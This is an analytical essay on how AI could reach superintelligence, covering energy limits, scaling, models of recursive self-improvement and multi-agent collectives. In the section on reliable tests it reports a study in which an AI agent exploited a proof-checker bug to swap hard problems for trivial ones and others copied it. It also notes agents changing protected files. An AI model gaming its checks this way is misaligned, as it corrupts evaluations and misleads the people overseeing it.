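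A human brain that uses 20 watts for 30 years consumes about 5.3 megawatt-hours. A training run that used 10 megawatts for 100 days would consume 24,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 4,600 such brains. But a model has to be trained only once before it can be copied. With more than 4,600 copies, the training energy per expert would fall below the human figure, although running the copies would take additional energy.

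The second copy would have the same knowledge and blind spots as the first, while a second human expert might notice the first one's mistakes. Copying therefore adds workers without directly raising their skill. It can raise skill indirectly, because one copy can spend a long time learning a difficult subject and every later copy starts with what it learned. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI developers could give a specialist AI many lifetimes' worth of simulated or replayed experience and then run many copies of it. They add that today's models still have clear limitations in continual learning.

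### Energy and data

The brain uses far less power than any comparable computer. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, it runs on about 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power used by the largest supercomputer. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* concludes that ASI is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because with present semiconductors it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument in 2015, claiming that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts and that hardware would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency.

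Sandberg replied to Krauss that assuming a number of operations for the brain and then calculating how much energy they would use "will give you any answer you want". Krauss's figure implied about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates. The energy estimate also depends on how much biological detail the computer reproduces. One detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model takes 13. An AI that does not imitate neurons at all might need far less or far more energy than a simulated brain.

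Sandberg's reply looks stronger now than it did in 2016. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the recent products of AI systems. These systems run on conventional chips, which shows that difficult intellectual work does not require terawatts. Because they are not superintelligent, they do not show how much power an ASI would need.

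People also learn from much less data than machines do. *Hostages* estimates that developers train the largest networks on about 10^13 words or word fragments, whereas a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, at least ten thousand times fewer. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since children also learn from what they see and touch, and their genes carry the results of evolution. Machines can still learn in less time. Sandberg cites a program that learned to complete analogies from 1.6 billion text snippets in 85 minutes. Needing so much data matters little where data is plentiful, but it is a serious handicap in subjects such as clinical medicine, where each new observation may be slow and expensive.

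Theory sets a limit on how well any agent can learn from little data. AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, makes the fewest prediction errors of any agent on average across all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and nobody has measured how close the brain comes to it.

### Narrow communication and deep models

In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people think as they do partly because they communicate so slowly. He compares how much an intelligence can compute with how much it can communicate:

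embodiment factor = compute power / communication bandwidth

For a desktop computer, he divides 10 billion operations a second by a billion bits a second and gets about 10. For a person, he divides 10^18 operations a second by 100 bits a second and gets about 10^16. Both figures are very rough, and the human one uses the computing power needed to simulate a brain as a stand-in for the brain's own. In a talk in Bedford, Lawrence (2026) put the same contrast in terms of time, saying that a computer would need about 20 minutes to communicate one second of its computation and a person would need 5 billion years.

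Because people can share so little of what they think, each has to build a private model of the world, including other people and themselves. They use these models to choose which few words to say and to work out what others mean. Lawrence gives the example of a man who comes home to find his partner silent and makes her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she realises that he already knows her mother is seriously ill. The gesture carries little information, but it means a great deal because they understand each other so well. A machine that can transmit data freely may have less need of such models and so may never form them.

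This account of how human abstraction arose is plausible, but it does not show that machines cannot match human abstraction. If narrow communication helps a mind form good models, engineers can restrict a machine's bandwidth, whereas nobody has found a way to widen a person's. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human writing already seems to let large models reason with human abstractions, though they are unsure whether this is enough.

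Alexander Lerchner proposes a further obstacle called the abstraction barrier. Systems trained mainly on human work might recombine existing concepts without being able to form new ones. According to the paper, a modern AI model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The comparison is partly unfair, because human societies also needed centuries of experiments to get there. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, which shows that AI can go beyond human examples in some fields. But those games have fixed rules and clear results, which most of science lacks.

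### Limits on any intelligence

Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a 20-watt brain could therefore rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Researchers disagree widely about how close the brain comes to this limit. Sandberg counted about one lost bit per nerve impulse and concluded that the brain uses about a hundred billion times more energy than the minimum. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* treats each new segment of a neuron's electrical waveform as erasing the old one. This gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, which the paper describes as a rough reference, close to the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and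 communication. The paper also estimates that modern computers use about a billion times their own minimum, which would leave chips far more room for improvement than neurons.

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but it does not limit how much useful thinking a system gets from each bit it erases. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) treats that as a separate quantity that depends on how well the computation is organised.

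Physics also limits how fast signals can travel, how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. There are about 2.6 × 10^120 combinations of 400 yes-or-no choices, so checking them all would take more operations than that. No intelligence can solve such problems by brute force, though good shortcuts often exist. Genewein and colleagues say an ASI could not play provably perfect chess, but could play extremely well without searching every possible game.

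Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. An intelligence also has to work with incomplete and imprecise observations. Where simulation is not accurate enough, it has to wait for experiments, and thinking a thousand times faster than we do would not speed up the growth of a cell culture by the same factor.

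### Faster, more numerous or more intelligent

Machines could do human-level thinking faster, for longer and in greater numbers than people, because they can process information quickly, do not depend on particular hardware and can be copied. These advantages do not show that a machine could have an idea that no person could have, but they might be enough to meet DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of very fast human-level systems would qualify, although that would depend on how well the systems worked together.

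Memory, input speed and shared experience are better evidence that a single machine could exceed any person. A researcher cannot read a whole scientific literature in one lifetime. A group can divide it up but may miss connections between papers that different members have read. One system that had read all of it could look for those connections directly.

None of the six advantages guarantees better reasoning or new concepts. The brain also has at least a hundred times as many synapses as the largest artificial networks have parameters, although the two are only loosely comparable. Engineers can keep enlarging networks, but whether larger ones reason better depends on their training.

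## How an AI system could grow beyond human level

Three of DeepMind's four pathways could take a single AI system beyond human level: scaling, new methods and recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect these to happen in parallel, with progress on one speeding up the others.

### Scaling and effective compute

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, or compute. Over the past decade, AI performance has improved along fairly smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as developers increased all three together. Increasing only one works less well. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, for example, outperformed larger models trained on too little data.

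A more efficient algorithm has much the same effect as extra chips, so forecasters use a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors.

| Factor | Growth per year | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | Six decades of better hardware | Chips keep improving at the old rate |
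| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | The last decade | Investors keep increasing spending at the same rate |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | About a decade of image models, and a shorter record for language models | Savings measured at a fixed level of performance also apply to the most advanced models |

Multiplying the factors gives 11.25, rounded down to 10. The third factor, yearly efficiency gains, comes from studies of how much compute developers need to match an older result, such as that of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. A later estimate based on many benchmarks puts these gains at about sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5.

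If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be 10 billion times greater after ten years. Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last, since spending would have to rise about 9,500-fold over the decade. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending stays flat. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The lower cost would not necessarily make AI systems more capable.

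Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they are not. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Many algorithmic improvements therefore help only if compute keeps growing. In an extreme case, capability would equal min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeded T, better algorithms would add nothing until developers acquired more compute.

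It is less certain how much the extra compute would increase ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to a model's score, and this relationship has roughly held over many orders of magnitude. Each further 15 points therefore requires ten times as much compute as the last. The index has no natural unit, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in intelligence.

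Advocates of scaling often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". If intelligence is largely a matter of search, more compute allows more search and so more intelligence. But brute force fails on almost every realistic problem, so compute must also go into finding better ways to search.

### Data and cost

Developers may run out of high-quality training text later this decade. AI can generate more text, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. A more promising method is to have a model use extra compute on each problem, then train the next model on the best solutions. The new model can quickly produce what the old one found only after a long search, and it can start its own search from there. AlphaZero improved at board games this way. Simulated environments can also supply unlimited practice.

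These methods work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody has a simulator of diplomacy or clinical medicine accurate enough to replace experience. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it, but the evidence for this is much stronger in some fields than in others.

Cost could become a limit sooner if progress depends mainly on scale. Larger systems need more chips, electricity and sites for data centres, and they spend a growing share of their time moving data between chips. More efficient designs offset some of these demands. In a "mixture of experts" model, for example, each input uses only part of the network, so developers can add parameters without a matching increase in the computation needed for each answer. Revenue from AI could also pay for expansion, but only if it grows as fast as the costs.

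### New methods

Developers of today's leading models first train a large neural network to predict data that people have produced, mostly text. They then refine it through further training and release it with its parameters fixed. Genewein and colleagues report relatively broad agreement that this approach is not enough for AGI.

The way AI models are trained and used has already changed considerably. Later stages of training, in which models often learn by trial and error on artificial tasks, have begun to use more compute than the first stage. Models also do more work on each question by reasoning at length, comparing possible answers and using tools such as code interpreters.

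Other changes would address known weaknesses. Continual learning would let a model keep learning after release without forgetting what it knew. New architectures could reduce the computation needed to work with long documents. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation needed to compare every part of a text with every other part quadruples when the text doubles in length. In alternatives such as Mamba, the computation only doubles. Researchers are also trying to give AI agents better world models, internal representations that agents can use to predict the results of their actions.

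The machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun has called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building systems that learn how the world behaves, largely by observing it, and that plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

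Genewein and colleagues also regard world models as important, but they think developers might be able to add them to present systems. They find some theoretical support in AIXI, an ideal agent that consists of a perfect predictor and a planner. In principle, the predictor could do most of the difficult work. A huge network trained to predict a wide range of data roughly approximates that predictor, and developers could then add planning. They call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. It leaves open whether the training data contain enough information about cause and effect, which is close to LeCun's worry. Even if LeCun is right, his argument counts against only one way of building AI and leaves others open, including his own.

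A more radical change might involve analogue computers or networks whose units fire in pulses like neurons. It could greatly reduce the energy or data needed, but there is no trend from which to predict when it will happen or what new obstacles it will bring.

### Recursive improvement

Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, has begun on a small scale. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose programs and automated tests select the best. It has found improvements to chip circuits and faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly.

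Genewein and colleagues compare changes to an AI's code and hardware to genetic evolution, and the accumulation of useful data to culture. Papers, software tools and worked solutions produced by one AI can help the next. People have become more capable in recent history mainly through culture, because their genes change slowly. AI developers can change code within days, so the "genetic" kind of improvement could matter much more for AI.

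A simple equation shows when the loop would accelerate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of software, measured by how efficiently AI uses computers, and L the amount of research labour. Then:

rate of improvement in A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to research effort, and it is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. L therefore grows in step with A. Substituting A for L and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

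growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes two years.

| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0 | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
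| 2nd | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 1.4 years | 4 years |
| 4th | 3 months | 1.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 1 year | 8 years |
| All of the first ten | 4 years | 10 years | 150 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. In the first case, the doubling time halves every round, as in Chalmers's limiting case. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this pattern in 1985. It requires that researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find, so it is the model's extreme case. In the second case, progress also accelerates, but the doubling time takes four rounds to halve. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving, but progress becomes very slow.

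Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because A measures how many AI researchers a computer can run, not how intelligent each one is. He suggests it may set a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more.

### Why the length of each round matters

In the equation, every improvement takes effect immediately, but in practice researchers have to run experiments, train a new model and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the "generation time". He proves that a true singularity, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date, is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each round takes at least a week, for example, only 52 can take place in a year, and each adds a finite amount to A.

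Growth without a singularity can still be very fast. Suppose every round takes two years and adds the square of the current level, A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five rounds, or ten years, it exceeds 3 million. A remains finite at every date, but it would still be hard to keep up with.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that better software could shorten the rounds. In a LessWrong post on the paper, they note that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could go on speeding up both. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects training times to reach some minimum. He also thinks hardly anyone in the field expects infinite growth in reality. The dispute is about how far AI would improve before the acceleration ended, which cannot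 be calculated from the equation because it contains no upper limit.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In this model, λ divided by β gives the long-run number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the ratio is above 1, a fully automated loop would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their estimates ranged from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1. They also found serious problems with the data, because nobody has good measures of research effort or its results. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research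 effort both triple each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other sectors and the extra investment that a richer economy could afford. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if further tasks are automated fast enough. The result shows that modest progress in other sectors can make up for diminishing returns in software. Complete automation of software research is an input to the simulation, so the result does not show that it is possible.

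The research organisation Forethought has also considered loops that pass through hardware. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The hardware loops are more likely to sustain acceleration but are probably slower, since they depend on laboratories and factories.

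*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These are informed guesses, and not fully independent of the other estimates, since Davidson worked on several of the studies. They suggest that even researchers who take an explosion seriously think a large but limited jump is more likely than decades of progress in a few months.

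### Measured progress up to late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and more than five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

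By May 2026 the best model on METR's chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time at tasks of that length. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer show whether progress is accelerating.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's data up to September 2026 give 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and has since stayed roughly constant. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a tenfold increase every year would produce about the same growth. The comparison is rough and relies on overlapping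 data, but it suggests that scaling and ordinary research could explain the recent pace without a runaway loop.

A self-improvement loop could nevertheless be close to taking off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles. An AI research programme could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be fast with the number below 1.

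Direct evidence on the feedback comes mostly from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. These figures show rapidly increasing use, but they do not measure how much faster the research goes.

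### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research, for which they use 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one additional ECI point.
3. The number of ECI points gained for each proportional increase in software efficiency, about 6.5.

Progress would accelerate without extra people or compute if the product of the two quantities exceeded 1. The second would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

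They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity when it appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Productivity that grows by 9 per cent with each point quadruples over 16 points. By this calculation, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

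The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey in which people judged their own productivity with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Coding is also only part of research, so the gain for the whole process is smaller than the gain for engineers.

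The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency has been growing sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the return to research rises and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. With tenfold growth, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also list, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough for progress to accelerate. But if the surge in AI use at companies such as OpenAI means that research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation therefore cannot rule out that acceleration has begun, though the steady rise in ECI scores gives no sign of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

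### Experiments and uneven progress

Thorstad expects AI research to get harder, as semiconductor research did. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it could take little more than a year to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in productivity, because the same money would pay for more AI researchers. This is a strong answer for the part of research that consists of thinking.

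The compute needed for experiments could limit how much AI researchers speed up progress. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold but the compute for experiments did not, most of them would be waiting for results. More able researchers could choose better experiments, and more efficient algorithms could reduce the compute each one needs. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

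AI is also likely to improve some parts of its own development much faster than others, which would create bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the lagging part limits further progress.

The resulting AI's abilities could be similarly uneven. The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, which is relatively easy to test, but not at law, management or medicine. AI could therefore improve at the first without improving at the others, which is one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The gains might still spread to other fields if the narrow system discovered, for example, how to learn new subjects from very little data.

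### New concepts and reliable tests

Lerchner argues that AI faces an abstraction barrier because computation cannot produce fundamentally new concepts without an agent whose experience connects symbols to physical reality. Philosophers disagree about whether experience is necessary. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI might learn to form concepts by interacting with its surroundings, and that many fast systems could together surpass people even if each one stayed near human level. Even if both replies are right, progress would still have to wait for experiments.

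Any improvement loop also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new version is better. General intelligence has no clear test, and people can't check an AI's answers against their own once it far surpasses them. AI systems under strong pressure to score well also find flaws in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Using those scores to train the next generation would have rewarded skill at exploiting the bug.

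AI could help evaluate AI systems by writing new tests as fast as old ones become useless, competing against other systems or watching for unexpected behaviour. Developers could also judge AI by its contribution to scientific progress, which is harder to fake than a test score. But this feedback is sparse and slow, so each round of an improvement loop that relied on it would take longer.

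## Superintelligence arising from many AI systems working together

A group of AI systems could be superintelligent even if each system in it were only about as able as a person. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a separate pathway because it does not depend on better individual models. This pathway requires enough computers to run many agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps) and a good way of organising their work. Getting enough computers may be the easier part. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, developers could run ten billion agents for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

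### Copies, markets and services

In a centrally directed collective, one system divides a task, gives the parts to copies of the same model and combines the results. Human organisations struggle to do this at scale. A chief executive can take in only so much information, so large firms put layers of managers between the top and the people doing the work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk, almost literally, to every employee.

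Identical copies can also share what they learn, but only to a limited extent. In a LessWrong discussion, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one participant notes that training a model on one task slightly worsens its performance on others. Merging a million copies, each trained on a different task, would therefore not produce one model of the same size with every skill.

In a market, agents with different skills and owners buy and sell work, and prices and auctions, rather than a central director, determine which agent does what. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* sorts groups of agents by how many leaders they have, how many users instruct them and how many companies supply them. A directed collective of copies could have one leader, one user and one supplier, while an agent economy would have many of each.

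The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different arrangement, comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and one of the tasks is developing new services. Once the services cover everything people want done, they together have general and possibly superhuman ability, though no single agent pursues long-term goals. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues likewise argue for combining agents whose abilities and resources developers limit, instead of only making single agents more capable.

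Drexler's system is technically plausible, but customers seem to want something less bounded. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes personal agents from Meta, OpenAI and others that monitor a user's email and accounts and act without waiting for instructions. One of them detected the wrong project number in an email to a town office and drafted a correction.

### How a group could gain abilities

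Dividing work among AI agents can save resources as well as time. Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, compared a single agent with a group of agents on the same large set of files. It projected that the single agent would process about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments), because it has to keep re-reading the record of its earlier work. The group, in which each file went to exactly one worker, used 5.6 million. The comparison probably overstates the group's advantage, since Doubleword extrapolated the first figure from a run covering about 7 per cent of the files, and the two set-ups used different models.

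The savings can pay for more agents, and a larger group can support specialists that would have too little to do in a small one. If a better division of labour cuts the cost of each task by 20 per cent, the same budget pays for 25 per cent more work, and five such rounds would roughly triple the group's output. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive improvement. It differs from simply adding agents because each round pays for the next, but it stops when the group can find no new savings.

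Human societies grew more capable partly through specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Today's AI agents often specialise only superficially, since most groups consist of one general model running under different instructions. The gains of these groups often come from working in parallel, and it is an open question whether near-identical agents can complement one another as different human experts do.

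Writers call an ability "emergent" when a group has it and no member does. Groups can meet this definition easily, because ten agents can read ten books in an hour when one cannot. A more useful test is whether an organised group achieves more than the same agents would working separately with the same total resources. To show this, researchers would have to compare the group with a single agent given equal compute and plenty of time, and with the best result from many separate attempts. Evidence of superintelligence would also have to cover many fields and include comparisons with large groups of human experts.

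Some tests of cooperation can't supply this evidence because their rules make a group necessary. *AgentWorld* (2026), for example, sets 100 tasks in a simulated game world, each for 3 to 20 agents. No agent can complete a task alone, because the designers gave the agents different skills, equipment and starting places. Success would show that the agents can coordinate.

### Why sequential work limits the gain

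Suppose a software project would take one human-level agent 10,000 hours. Separate agents could do 9,800 hours of it at the same time, such as writing and testing components. The remaining 200 hours consist of design decisions that each depend on the one before. With n agents, the project takes:

time in hours = 200 + 9,800 / n

The table also shows what happens if every agent spends six minutes reading messages from each of the others.

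| Agents | Hours with no messages | Speed-up | Hours with messages | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,180 | 8.5 | 1,181 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 298 | 34 | 308 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 48 | 310 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 201 | 50 | 1,201 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 50 | 10,200 | 0.98 |

Without messages, no number of agents can finish more than 50 times faster than one, because the 200 hours cannot be divided among them. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Thorstad expects this kind of bottleneck in AI research. With messages, a group of about 310 agents finishes fastest, and 100,000 agents take longer than one. Real groups avoid most of this delay by restricting who talks to whom, though someone then has to decide what to pass on.

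Making each agent ten times faster would cut the 200 hours to 20, even where adding agents would not help. Speed therefore matters for DeepMind's ASI standard, which requires doing ten years of expert work in about one. If the experts needed the whole decade because each discovery depended on the last, a collective working at human speed could not meet the standard, however large it was.

The share of research that must be done in sequence may change as people and machines find better ways to divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of explosive growth usually estimate how fast the supply of research effort will grow, but not how fast the ability to use that effort in parallel will grow.

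### Experiments with groups of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group: agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents talking among themselves, and a mixture of the last two. They ran 260 configurations on six tests, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total compute.

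Groups of agents with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Groups whose agents talked among themselves did 9.2 per cent better on web browsing. On a planning game in which each step restricts the next, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times by the paper's measure, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work.

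The 45 per cent threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains less than two-fifths of the variation in performance. The study also held total compute constant, so each agent in a group had less of it. That is the right way to isolate the effect of organisation, but it does not show what happens when developers add compute along with agents, as they would when building a superintelligent collective.

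The models in that study may also have been bad at working together. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI noted that many groups of agents relied on elaborate instructions and predicted that developers would train agents to collaborate. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

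Recent results are better. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly made the work faster.

Better organisation can still raise the success rate. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that assigns responsibilities to agents and has them review shared work, raised the pass rate on a test of long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. Each figure is an average of only two runs. With one model, the agents completed many more new features but also changed protected files more often, so they broke slightly more existing features.

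The best evidence for emergence in the stricter sense comes from a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Understanding AI, groups scored higher than single agents on some tests even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and on one task only the group finished. Groups helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. The paper shows that such gains are possible, but it covers too few tasks to show how common they are.

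The most famous result is hard to interpret. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about 100 years of agent time. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not checked because such runs are expensive. He attributed less than 10 per cent of the result to using many agents and the rest to the underlying model.

### What another million agents would add

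Estimates of the gain from adding agents differ enough to change the outlook for recursive improvement. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ, the return to research effort in his equation, at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents, so doubling the number of agents would multiply output by 1.4 to 1.6. Naam notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes output would double, while Chan and colleagues (2026) assume software would improve 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, a fully automated research loop on fixed hardware would accelerate only if β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, were below 0.6.

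Naam is more pessimistic than Ord. He thinks the clearest experiments with larger groups show logarithmic gains at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. Going from one agent to a billion would then bring only nine times the gain of going from one to ten. This is a strong argument against the idea that adding agents alone will produce repeated breakthroughs. But Naam is looking at how hard a problem a group can solve, while Ord's figure is for how much work it gets done, so they could both be right. Test scores also have a maximum, which can make gains appear to level off.

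Speeding up AI research can also make AI more capable, because faster experiments lead to a better next model. Brown did not rule out that groups of agents could make this research three times faster, but he did not expect a hundredfold gain soon. Nobody yet knows whether a given amount of compute is more useful in a larger group of agents or in a larger model.

### Are firms, science and markets already superintelligent?

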